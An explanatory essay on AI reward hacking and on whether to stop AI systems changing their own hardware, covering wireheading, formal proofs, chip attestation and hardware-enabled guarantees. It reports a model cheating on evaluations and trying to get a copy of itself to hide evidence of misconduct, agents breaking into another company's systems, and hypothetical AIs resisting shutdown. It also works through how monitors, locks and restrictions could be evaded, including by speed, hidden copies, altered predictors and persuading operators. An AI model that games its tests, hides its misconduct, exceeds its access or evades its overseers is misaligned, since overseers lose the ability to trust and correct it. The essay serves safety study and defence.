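The evaluation was meant to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The suite contains more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this model's result depended heavily on how those attempts were counted.

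| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts does not solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its best competitors.

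GPT-5.6 Sol changed its submissions and read things it should not have seen. In the two examples METR describes, it did not alter itself or the code that scored it. Nothing in the tasks encouraged cheating, although METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often it happens. METR doesn't say whether OpenAI's training had rewarded similar tricks, so it is hard to tell whether the model has a general habit of cheating or was reusing specific tricks that had worked in training.

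OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR finds it reassuring that people noticed this behaviour, because it suggests they would also notice more serious problems. It would worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

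During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A later METR report concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### Is there a tendency to tamper?

There is strong evidence that a process which selects for high scores will often find ways to raise them without doing the task. This happened with Eurisko's hand-written rules, with agents that edited their own Python code and with language models trained on reward. These systems have little in common except that a selection process favoured whatever scored well and that they could affect the score. A system can do this without wanting reward, as Eurisko's H59 did, since it was a short rule that could not want anything.

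There is much less evidence that trained systems seek control over their reward as an end in itself. The comparison model in Anthropic's 2024 study never altered its reward function in 100,000 trials. In the self-grading experiment, grade inflation on film reviews disappeared when the grades no longer determined the reward. None of these cases meets Turner's criterion for conceding that standard training had produced a reward optimizer.

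GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 study are the hardest results for a sceptic to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests that nobody had designed to produce cheating, and Anthropic's model went beyond the tricks it had learned. Both results suggest that a habit of cheating can carry over to new situations. Such a habit could be dangerous even if the model never thinks about reward. But neither result shows a model trying to gain lasting control of its evaluator, as the long-term planner in Cohen's argument would.

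It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is. The Eurisko incidents are anecdotes, and the one detailed case from the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from a single run. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking case of cheating than an uneventful experiment, which makes cheating look more common than it is. However, they may also have missed some cases.

The cases are more alike in where the cheating happened. Each system used the part of the evaluation that it could most easily reach: a slot for a creator's name, the code that wrote a log, a grade in its own output, a file in its working directory or a set of poorly hidden tests. In two cases, people had already protected the scoring or told the system to leave it alone. To predict how a system might cheat, a designer should therefore look first at everything the system can read or write that affects its score, including the records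 used to calculate it.

### No known case of altered hardware

All these systems changed code, stored records or text. There is no known public record of an AI system altering the hardware it was running on to raise its score. Eurisko helped design circuits in the early 1980s, and produced a compact device that computed two logical functions at once, as a building block for three-dimensional chips. But it could not rebuild the Xerox computers it ran on. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not even change the weights of its language model.

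The nearest precedent comes from research on evolving electronic circuits. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a search program rearranged the connections on a circuit board and kept the arrangements that came closest to producing a regular oscillating signal. One successful circuit worked as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. The search had changed physical connections and exploited the way the experiment measured success. But it did not alter the separate computer it ran on, so this was reward hacking through hardware rather than hardware self-modification.

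The lack of hardware tampering cases is weak evidence about what a system with more access would do. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, where the agents could not modify the host computer. The models in the self-grading experiment could only produce text. These systems had no realistic opportunity to tamper with their hardware, and they had easier ways to raise their scores. An agent doesn't need to alter a chip if it can raise its score by editing a log. Hardware would become a more attractive target if designers secured the software but left the agent in control of the machine running it.

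## What are the reasons for restricting hardware changes?

The case for restricting hardware changes depends on predictions, because nobody has publicly reported an AI system altering its own hardware to raise its score. An agent that could reach the machinery behind its reward might set the reward to its maximum, which is a form of wireheading, and then either stop working or start defending what it had gained. Hardware changes can also cause problems without wireheading, because a new processor or an extra server can make the tests, monitoring and shutdown arrangements designed for the old machine ineffective.

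### An AI that stops working

In the milder prediction, a wireheaded AI becomes inert. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post, considers the familiar story of an AI that is rewarded for making paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Its author asks why the AI would not directly increase its reward number, which would be quicker and more certain. Advanced AIs would then tend to "brick" themselves, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything except their reward. Developers could make the reward harder to tamper with, but a more intelligent AI would get past the safeguard and then brick itself too.

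Some writers welcome wireheading. They argue that an easily reached reward is a safeguard if an AI can reach it before it can threaten people, and that protecting the reward hardware would remove this safeguard. Others would use wireheading to contain a very capable AI, which would settle into a loop of maximum reward instead of acting on the world.

Wireheading might not limit the risk from self-improving AI for long. Yampolskiy reports the view that nobody would have a reason to fund machines that wirehead, since they would do nothing useful. He also expects machines that don't wirehead to outcompete those that do, at least up to about human level. Developers whose AI had wireheaded and stopped working would probably restart it with a better-protected reward, and repeat this until one kept working.

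An AI can also do harm by stopping. According to *Levels of AI self improvement*, another draft of Turchin's paper, an AI that hacks its reward will probably halt, which would be catastrophic if it already governed the Earth. An AI that ran a power grid could cause deaths if it merely stopped responding.

It is also unclear whether maximum reward would stop an AI from thinking. *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the brain-research company Numenta, gives a reason for each outcome. An intense drug high disrupts people's thinking, perhaps because the brain's reward system takes part in normal thought. If an AI worked the same way, anyone could turn it off. But if reward played no part in its planning, it would think as clearly as before and could try to take control of its off switch.

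If an AI is still learning, a huge reward could change its neural network's weights enough to ruin the network. But many training programs limit the size of each adjustment, and an AI that understood the danger could choose a smaller reward.

### An AI that defends its reward

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a wireheading AI would be dangerous. It compares the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The cub grows into a grizzly that can take the fish from its trainer's hand, and no longer has a reason to do tricks. An AI that understood its own training could likewise overwrite the memory location that holds its reward and receive the maximum reward at every step, even when nobody had given it a task.

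People would try to stop an AI from tampering with its reward if they noticed. On this argument, an AI that expected to tamper later would have a reason to protect itself now, behave well and hide its intentions until it could prevent people from intervening. It would also need electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wanted reward, so it might try to control the industries that supply them. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues likewise conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

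A participant in the Numenta discussion objects that an AI could protect its reward with much less effort. Drug addicts usually hide their habit from their families rather than imprison or kill them. An AI could threaten anyone who approached the off switch, and after some deaths, perhaps hundreds, people would leave it alone. Another participant replies that an AI built to maximise has nothing else to do with its effort. A chess player who is already winning still makes the best move available, even if it only raises the chance of victory from 99.999 to 99.9991 per cent.

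The two participants disagree about whether effort has any downside for the AI. Suppose keeping its false reward is worth 10 to the AI, the maximum for the chess agent described earlier. An extra precaution that raises the chance of keeping it by 0.0001 percentage points is then worth only 0.00001, so a tiny penalty for effort would outweigh the benefit. But if designers subtracted that penalty from the reward, it would no longer affect an AI that had overwritten its reward.

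### Time horizon, limits on reward and fear of shutdown

How hard an AI would defend its reward depends partly on how much it values the future, since a more patient agent has more to lose from being turned off. Suppose the chess agent has fixed its reward at 1 a step and expects people to turn it off after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent tampering is worth 10, and the shutdown would reduce that by 1.2, or about 12 per cent. With a factor of 0.99, permanent tampering is worth 100, and the shutdown would reduce that by about 82.

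The extreme case is an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. It loses nothing by spending a million steps on securing itself first, because no finite delay affects the average. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and speculates that they would tend to seek nearly all available resources. This is a tendency across many possible reward functions, and the paper notes that designers try to specify a good one rather than picking one at random.

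A limit on reward removes one motive for gathering resources. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number as its score. A memory of n bits can hold whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each added bit roughly doubles the largest possible score. An agent whose reward has no upper limit would therefore always gain from another bit, while an agent that cannot value any reward above 1 needs only one bit for its score and would gain nothing from more.

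A limit on reward has to be built into how the agent makes decisions. If designers only wrote a reward program that never returned more than 1, an agent that valued larger numbers could replace the program. The forum post *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* therefore proposes an agent that treats every reward other than 0 or 1 as 0. This agent would have no use for hardware that stores giant numbers, but it would still want to secure its 1. Suppose honest work gave it a 95 per cent chance of a 1, and tampering gave it only a 90 per cent chance because people might catch and penalise it. It would then work honestly. Faster hardware could reverse that choice if it let the agent finish tampering before anyone reacted. The post raises this problem of speed and expresses doubt that the scheme is safe.

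Even if each reward is capped, the total can keep growing. An agent that received at most 1 per step and did not discount the future would still gain from every additional step. It would therefore have a strong reason to collect spare parts to keep itself running, even though it would have no reason to collect memory for a bigger score.

Whether an agent tries to avoid shutdown depends on how it values being off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that an idealised agent with exact knowledge of how its environment works implicitly assigns death a reward of 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for the agent if its rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0.

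In the chess example, honest play was worth 6 with a discount factor of 0.9. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change which moves are best, but honest play would now be worth −4, while being off would still be worth 0, so the agent would prefer to be off. Fixing its reward at the new maximum would also be worth 0, so a wireheaded agent of this kind would have no reason to resist being shut down. But the agent would also be useless, since it would try to shut itself down before playing a game. Designers can keep this preference from depending on the reward scale by adding death to the agent's model and assigning death a reward they choose.

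A wireheaded AI is likely to be dangerous if it plans far ahead, can still plan once its reward is at the maximum, and loses reward when people turn it off. If it lacks any of these properties, it is likely to be harmless. Researchers can choose these properties in a formal model, but nobody can reliably determine whether a large trained network has them. That uncertainty is a reason to keep such a network away from the hardware that computes its reward.

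### Safeguards that depend on the hardware

Every software safeguard runs on hardware. A permission check, for example, is a comparison that a processor carries out, and an altered processor could pass a check that should fail. As with the warehouse robot's altered adder, reading the code would not reveal the change, and a self-test might not help because it would run on the same altered chip. This is a strong argument for protecting processors, firmware and the circuits that control memory, but a much weaker one for protecting parts that cannot change programs' results, such as a spare battery.

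Safety tests and proofs also apply only to the hardware they were designed for. Suppose the robot's makers prove that only the counting program can write to the memory cell that holds the total. Their proof needs axioms about the hardware, including one that only the processor can write to memory. If the robot then adds a network card that can write to memory directly, every statement in the proof about the program remains true, but the card can now change the total.

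A change in speed alone can invalidate a test. For example, a monitor that checks the memory cell every tenth of a second will always catch the robot if overwriting the cell and restoring it takes three-tenths of a second. A processor ten times as fast would finish in three-hundredths of a second, so about 70 per cent of attempts would fall between two checks, even though the monitor still worked as it did when it passed its test.

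Extra computing power can let an AI act faster than humans can oversee it. If an AI takes 1,000 actions a day and its supervisors can review no more than that, a hundredfold increase in hardware could let it take 100,000, of which they could review 1 per cent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the danger from AI agents grows with computing power, because more computing power makes an agent more likely to be skilled enough at tasks such as hacking and deception to escape control, and would let an escaped agent do more damage.

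More hardware does not always make an AI proportionally more capable or more dangerous. *Levels of AI self improvement* notes that in computer chess, search depth grows roughly with the base-3 logarithm of the number of positions examined. A hundred times as much hardware would therefore let a program look only about four moves further ahead, and less if the processors divided the work inefficiently. Supervisors could also use part of any new computing power for automated monitoring. The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own, which more computing power would generally make safer. These points weaken the case for a fixed limit on hardware, but not the case for letting people decide when an AI that acts on its own gets more of it.

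Finally, people can shut down only the equipment they know about. The off switch on the warehouse robot would not stop a second copy of its program on a rented server. If an AI had copied itself to 20 machines and its operators had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they would have only about a 36 per cent chance of finding all 20. Monitoring has the same weakness, because people can't inspect the memory of a computer they don't know about. Turchin's draft recommends tighter control over chip factories and the orders they receive.

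### What a restriction would cost

An AI that could not change its hardware could not repair it. This matters most where people are far away. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that needed permission to switch from a damaged computer to its backup might fail before permission arrived. Repair can also protect the evaluator. If a memory cell that holds part of the reward starts to fail, leaving it unrepaired could corrupt the reward signal that the restriction is meant to protect.

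The loss of efficiency depends on how broadly the restriction defines a hardware change. Many computers automatically adjust their clock speeds and power limits to save energy and avoid overheating. A ban that counted these adjustments as hardware changes would stop an AI from lowering its own power limit at night. If the ban also covered hardware for the AI's successors, it would rule out the circuit improvements that Google and OpenAI attribute to their models, even though engineers decide whether to use those improvements.

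Restricted systems may also be less capable. Yampolskiy raises this possibility for designs that hide or hardwire the reward function. He expects such designs to work for early systems but backfire with superintelligent ones, partly because an AI that realised its designers had limited its access to the reward function might try to influence them. The loss of capability is easier to see with hardware restrictions, since a competitor whose AI could add machines whenever it needed them might finish the same work sooner. Developers would then have an incentive to abandon the restriction or never adopt it.

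Restricting hardware changes might also push an AI towards riskier changes. *Levels of AI self improvement* considers an AI that its makers have confined to one computer. It could not upgrade its hardware, so it would do better to learn and to write itself better rules for thinking. The draft guesses that these methods alone might make it 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent, which could be enough for it to escape. The figures are speculative, but the argument is plausible. If an AI's makers block hardware changes without monitoring changes to its code and learning, it may just improve in those ways instead.

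### Replacing hardware without changing what it does

Some hardware changes are arguably among the safest changes an AI can make to itself. If a new processor gives the same output as the old one for every input, the AI's weights, code and goals stay the same. Retraining the AI or rewriting its main algorithm offers no such guarantee. In a draft, Turchin classifies better access to computing resources as a gradual and predictable improvement, and he expects low-level changes to be more likely than others to preserve an AI's goals. Salib made an exception for faster processors in his argument that AIs would avoid improving themselves.

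"Safe" here means that the hardware change preserves the AI's goals. People benefit only if they were content with those goals and with their ability to supervise the AI. An AI that already planned to deceive its operators would keep that plan on the new processor and carry it out faster.

Preserving a machine's function exactly is also harder than it seems. Computers round the results of arithmetic with fractions, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Two accelerators that divide up the same calculation differently can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same network. This usually makes no practical difference, but it occasionally changes a close decision.

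A description of what a part computes leaves out some of its physical properties. Two memory modules might store data identically even though only one contains a radio transmitter. The evolved circuit that picked up a signal from a nearby computer relied on properties that a diagram of its logic would not have shown. Replacing a part with an identical model from the same supplier carries little risk of introducing unexpected properties. Replacing it with a faster part that runs the same programs carries a greater risk, and also changes the timing that monitors may depend on.

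### Three possible scopes

The broadest restriction would ban an AI from making any hardware changes. Engineers could still repair and upgrade a warehouse robot, but the robot could not adjust its own clock speed, order a part or rent a server.

A narrower restriction would cover only the evaluator and the safety parts. The robot could add a processor for planning, but it could not change the camera, the counter, the memory cell that holds the total, the off switch or the equipment that records its actions.

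Under a third arrangement, the robot could propose any change, but someone independent of it would have to test and approve it first. If the robot asked for a faster processor, engineers might fit one to a duplicate robot and repeat the safety tests before deciding. The table shows how each scope would apply to five changes.

| Change the robot wants to make | Ban on all hardware changes | Ban on changes to evaluator and safety parts | Outside approval and fresh testing |
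|---|---|---|---|
| Lower its clock speed to save power | Forbidden | Allowed, if no safety part shares the clock | Allowed within a range that engineers have tested |
| Replace a failing memory module with an identical one | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the module holds the total | Allowed after a short check |
| Fit a better camera | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed after tests of the box count |
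| Add a processor in order to plan faster | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed after full safety tests |
| Rent a server and run a copy there | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the rule also covers new machines | Allowed only if shutdown and monitoring reach the server |

The danger that a wireheaded AI would defend its reward mainly supports the narrower ban, which stops the robot from changing its reward hardware but lets it change other parts. Lenat applied the same idea to code when he protected Eurisko's meta-level from modification. Yampolskiy draws a parallel with biology, where some regions of the human genome have hardly changed over evolutionary time, which suggests that evolution, too, tends to preserve certain critical parts. The protected parts also have to include whatever records the evidence, such as the log in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

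A narrower ban works best if the evaluator has its own processor and memory. The warehouse robot plans its movements and calculates its reward on the same processor, so protecting its evaluator would mean protecting almost the whole machine. Because all software depends on hardware, there is reason to give the evaluator separate hardware or, if that isn't done, to ban almost all hardware changes.

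The dangers of extra computing power and unknown equipment require a different rule. A ban on changing a robot's camera, counter and off switch would not stop it from renting a server, because doing so changes none of those parts. The robot would need approval for each additional machine, or an agreed limit on how much computing power it could use. That limit would not have to apply to replacement parts.

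Old tests and proofs may not hold for a new machine, so a natural response is to require approval and fresh testing when hardware changes. How well this works depends on how much testing people can do. According to *Levels of AI self improvement*, confirming that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. The draft gives a score of 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses as an example. Even that score would be weak evidence of improvement, because if there were no draws, two equally strong programs would produce a result at least that favourable to the new version about one time in six.

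Rare failures take far longer to rule out than common ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. According to the draft, the amount of testing needed will probably also grow exponentially with an AI's complexity. Engineers could keep testing manageable by matching the tests to the change, with a short check for an identical memory module and a full set of tests for a new kind of processor.

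A rule that restores the old hardware settings after a fixed time, unless someone approves the new ones, might be easier to implement than a restriction on changes, but it would also have to prevent a robot from repeating an unapproved change. Yampolskiy considers a similar rule for changes to a reward function and objects that an agent could make one temporary edit after another. A robot could do the same with its power limit.

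The case for a total ban on an AI changing its own hardware is strongest when people cannot properly test a change or could not undo a mistake, and when they can do the maintenance themselves. A powerful AI in a staffed data centre might meet these conditions, but a rover on Mars would not, because nobody there could replace a failed part.

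## Would a restriction on hardware hold against a capable system?

A restriction on an AI's hardware would hold if the system could not bypass it or had too little to gain from trying. Nobody has shown that one would hold against a system much more capable than its designers. Omohundro made one of the best-known objections to such restrictions and later proposed one of the more detailed plans for building better ones.

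### A lock as one more obstacle

Omohundro (2008) considered a simple restriction: locking up a system's hardware and not telling it how to reach its own machine code. He argued that an intelligent system would treat these measures as problems to solve in pursuing its goals. If the payoff were great enough, it would try to change the software that enforces the restriction. If that failed, it might persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. In his talk on the same paper, Omohundro called it hopeless to block every route to self-improvement and advised designers to work on what an improving system would want.

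The payoff determines how likely success must be before an agent would try to get past a restriction. Suppose the chess agent from earlier sections could get a faster processor only by getting past a lock. Honest play is worth 6 to the agent, or 6.9 with the faster processor. If the attempt fails, the designers switch the agent off after the current step, which leaves it with 0.6. An attempt with a probability p of success is worth 0.6 + 6.3p, so the agent would try only if p were above about 86 per cent. If the lock protected the agent's reward instead, success would be worth 9.6, and the agent would try whenever p was above 60 per cent.

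If failure had no consequences, the agent would gain from trying however small its chance of success, and it could keep trying. With an independent 1 per cent chance each time, 100 attempts would give it a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A lock is therefore much stronger if people notice failed attempts and respond to them.

Yampolskiy expects hidden or hardwired reward functions to fail with superintelligent systems. He thinks such a system would probably hack the protection or get around it through a third party. A restriction that depends on the system's ignorance also gets weaker as the system learns more. Yampolskiy points out that people have never had direct access to their own genes and neurons, but that science will probably change this soon.

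Some restrictions don't depend on the system's ignorance. Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, named mathematics, physics and cryptography as limits on any superintelligence. He estimated that the visible universe could perform 10¹²² operations, and concluded that even as a quantum computer it could not search 500 bits. Trying 500-bit keys one by one would indeed be impossible, because there are 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. But a quantum search needs only about the square root of that number of steps, roughly 2 × 10⁷⁵, so his claim about quantum computers holds only for keys longer than about 810 bits. No system, however intelligent, could find a long enough key by guessing, but it might still get the key from a careless person or a badly built device.

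### Changing the predictions instead of the goal

Even an unbreakable hardware restriction helps only if it protects the right parts. Many processors give programs different levels of privilege, called rings. Code in ring 0 controls the whole machine, while ordinary applications run in ring 3 and cannot alter ring 0. In an online debate about "tool AI", meaning AI that gives people advice instead of acting on its own, participants discussed whether designers could protect an AI's utility function by putting it in ring 0, and one of them replied with a counterexample.

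Suppose an agent chooses the action a that maximises u(w(a)), where w predicts the result of an action and u, the utility function, rates that prediction. In the counterexample, u is in ring 0 and w is in ring 3. Someone who can change only w can still make the agent pursue a different utility function, q. The new w works out the true result of each action and finds the action whose result q rates highest. It then outputs a prediction that u rates highly for that action, and one that u rates poorly for every other action.

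In the warehouse, u might count the full boxes the robot puts on the shelf, and q might measure the robot's battery charge.

| Action | True result | Output of the original w | Output of the altered w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve boxes | 10 full boxes, battery at 20 per cent | 10 full boxes | No full boxes |
| Tidy the floor | No full boxes, battery at 60 per cent | No full boxes | No full boxes |
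| Stay at the charger | No full boxes, battery at 100 per cent | No full boxes | 10 full boxes |

The robot shelves boxes with the original w but stays at the charger with the altered w, because u now gives that action a score of 10. An inspector who looked only at ring 0 would find nothing wrong.

This shows that protecting u is not enough, but not that an agent would make the change itself. A realistic agent would reject the altered w for the same reason it would reject a new u. The change could still come from an outsider, an error, or a selection process like the one that favoured H59 in Eurisko.

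The counterexample is a problem for a ban that covers only the evaluator and safety parts. Such a ban would not cover the robot's planning processor, but whoever altered that processor could redirect the robot.

Participants in the debate discussed two repairs. One participant suggested testing w on cases with known answers and cutting the agent's utility sharply if w failed, but thought this was probably too weak because w could be accurate on the test cases and wrong elsewhere. Another proposed using ring 0 for a small, reliable routine that blocked dangerous self-modifications, instead of for u. A critic answered that people who don't know how to write this routine can't know that it would be small. The routine would have to tell harmful changes from helpful ones, even though a false prediction and a much better plan can both raise the predicted utility. Comparing the predictions with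 the real shelf would expose the altered w, but only after the robot had acted on it.

### A copy on another machine

The counterexample came with a further question about what would happen if the AI left itself alone and wrote a nearly identical AI to run on new hardware. A ban on changing "its own" hardware would not cover this, because the original machine would not change. In his talk, Omohundro described a related problem with systems designed to be averse to changing themselves. Such a system might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not do itself, or add a layer of software on top of its original code and change only that layer.

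Regulators could broaden the rule to cover every machine that runs the AI, a copy of it, or a program it has written. Taken literally, the rule would then also cover any machine running a short script the AI wrote for a customer. Regulators would have to decide how similar to the AI a program must be to count as a copy. A successor with the same goals but different code would be a hard case.

They could instead restrict the machines. If every sufficiently powerful computer ran only approved programs, it would not matter which AI had written a program or who had rented the server.

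### The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compares AI development to building a stone arch. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so ancient builders supported it with a wooden form, which they removed when the arch was complete. Developers would likewise start with very limited systems that they could prove safe, then use them to design more powerful successors and prove that those are safe too.

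In a set of slides, Omohundro lists five properties that he would like developers to prove. The table applies them to the warehouse robot.

| Property to prove | What it could mean for the robot |
|---|---|
| The program runs only on specified hardware | It does not start on a rented server |
| It uses only specified resources | It stays within a fixed allowance of memory and power |
| It reliably shuts down in specified conditions | It stops if a check finds an unlisted part |
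| It limits self-improvement to specified types | It can improve its grip but cannot rewrite the counting program |
| Any computation that it starts keeps to these properties | The same limits apply to any program that it writes and runs |

In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) adds that early systems should not replicate autonomously. This addition and the fifth property would close much of the successor loophole. But they would not cover a robot that persuaded an engineer to copy its program, unless the formal model somehow included the engineer.

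To prove these properties, developers would build a formal model of the hardware and software the program runs on, then prove that the program obeys its constraints within that model. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) suggests that, as a fallback, a system should shut down if any measurement of its environment leaves a narrow range.

He still thinks, as he did in 2008, that external constraints are not enough, because a system with a reason to break its constraints would look for situations in which the model is wrong. He therefore wants designers to choose a utility function that makes the system "want" to obey, and also to prove from outside that it does obey. The proof is necessary because a willing system might not find a way to comply, or might understand the constraint differently from its designers.

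The strategy does not ban hardware self-modification. In the roadmap on his slides, the first system runs on standard hardware and helps design easier-to-model hardware for the second. This changes a successor's hardware and resembles the arrangement in which people test and approve each change. He concedes in the slides that existing hardware was not built for accurate modelling. The first system, on which all later ones depend, would therefore have the weakest guarantee.

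People can check an early system's proofs with a separate, simple program, so a faulty proof need not affect later systems. But that program cannot detect whether the early system's model of the next machine left out a component, like the network card that could write to the warehouse robot's memory.

Proofs about source code can also miss flaws in the program that runs. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, could insert a backdoor that appeared nowhere in the source. Omohundro concludes that developers need proofs at every level of a system.

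### Provably compliant hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this approach to all powerful computers. It uses the term "provably compliant hardware" for hardware that provably meets a formal specification. One example is a graphics processor that can run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification.

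People would write the specification, with help from AI. An AI that nobody needs to trust could then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The hardware or operating system would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. This is practical because proofs are much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of about 300 lines of code.

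Another device, which they call a provable meta-contract, would control changes to the rules themselves, for instance by requiring a vote. They also describe processors that need a steady supply of digital tokens. If the tokens expired quickly, whoever issued them could shut down an AI by stopping the supply. This would stop a copy of the AI only if the copy also ran on hardware that needed tokens.

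Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect powerful proof-carrying programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. AI would have to convert what a network had learned into ordinary code, and they admit that this might require an AI already as capable as people. Large language models are neural networks, so the full proposal would not apply to them as they are. A restriction on hardware is less demanding, because a proof that a chip stops when its tokens run out does not depend on what the network on that chip computes.

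They argue that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is correct for a digital design that the axioms describe completely. But axioms about a physical machine always leave something out, so a missing proof may mean only that the axioms are incomplete.

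### How a chip can attest to what it runs

People who are far from a machine need some way to find out which program it is running. A chip can provide evidence of this through a process called attestation. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's digital signatures, but only the private key can produce them.
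2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the next program before running it. Any change to the program would almost certainly change the fingerprint.
3. An inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number together and sends back the result.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. The random number shows that the chip produced the answer just now and did not save it from an earlier time.

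This would let an engineer in another city confirm that the warehouse robot had started with the approved counting program, but not whether the program worked well or whether somebody had taped a photograph over the lens.

The signature is reliable only while the private key stays secret. Designers can therefore seal the chip in an enclosure with sensors that measure conditions such as temperature, pressure and electric fields. If the sensors detect interference, the chip erases its key. It can then no longer produce valid signatures, so the machine fails its next inspection and people know to examine it.

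False alarms are a drawback. If each of 100,000 chips had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, about ten would lose their keys every year. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that destructive safeguards could let an attacker disable equipment by deliberately triggering them.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies these methods to the accelerators that run AI. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would authenticate data from the chip and help produce claims that outsiders could verify. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, both chips would lose their secret information. The response could optionally also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. The devices could authenticate messages to one another, so a rule could apply to a job running on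 many chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the second processor as a supervisor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could enforce a limit on total computation or allow only licensed uses. The paper calls these devices conceptual and recommends parallel work on simpler measures, such as offline licensing, under which a chip needs a renewable permit to keep working.

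*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, considers hardware built into new accelerators, hardware added to existing ones, and changes to firmware and software. A software change would probably be the quickest to install, but it would give the least protection against an AI that could alter the software on its own machine.

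One intended use of these guarantees is to support international treaties on AI, where the likely cheat is an owner with tools and access to the chip. An AI running on the chip, by contrast, usually cannot open the enclosure, but its programs run right beside the guarantee processor. That processor would therefore need its own memory and code that the AI could not write to, as would a well-protected evaluator.

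The word "flexible" in the name means people can change the rules after the chip leaves the factory. This is useful if a rule turns out to be wrong, but anyone who can change a rule can also remove it. Omohundro's 2008 point applies here, since an AI might try to persuade or deceive those people. Requiring several people in different organisations to approve a change would make this harder.

Suppose the rule allowed a program to run only on 64 named chips. A copy would not start on any other chip in the scheme, but it could still start on chips outside the scheme, including every accelerator sold before the scheme began, unless its owner had added the new hardware.

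### From the proof to the device

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a transistor failure. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

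Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden component. Inspectors might need the full design and permission to take the machine apart, and their access would create its own security risks. He concludes that people would have to combine any such proof with intensive, continuous physical inspection, and he doubts that the leading AI companies would agree to this. In *A realistic view of formal verification*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Brendan likewise describes the relationship between assured designs and manufactured objects as a threat to such guarantees.

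Much of Dickson's case concerns harder problems, such as proving that a DNA sequence could never hurt anyone, which would require a detailed model of the human body. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that the proposals also include narrower guarantees, such as AI hardware that works only in a certain place or until a certain date. A restriction on hardware changes is also a narrower guarantee and needs no model of the human body, but it still depends on whether the real device matches the design.

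Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody needs to verify arbitrary machines, because engineers can design verifiable ones. Chip designers already follow rules that allow for what their models leave out. A security proof needs to cover only a specified class of attackers, though for physical attacks it also needs a model of the device. He agreed that the transition would be dangerous, because people would still be using equipment not designed for verification.

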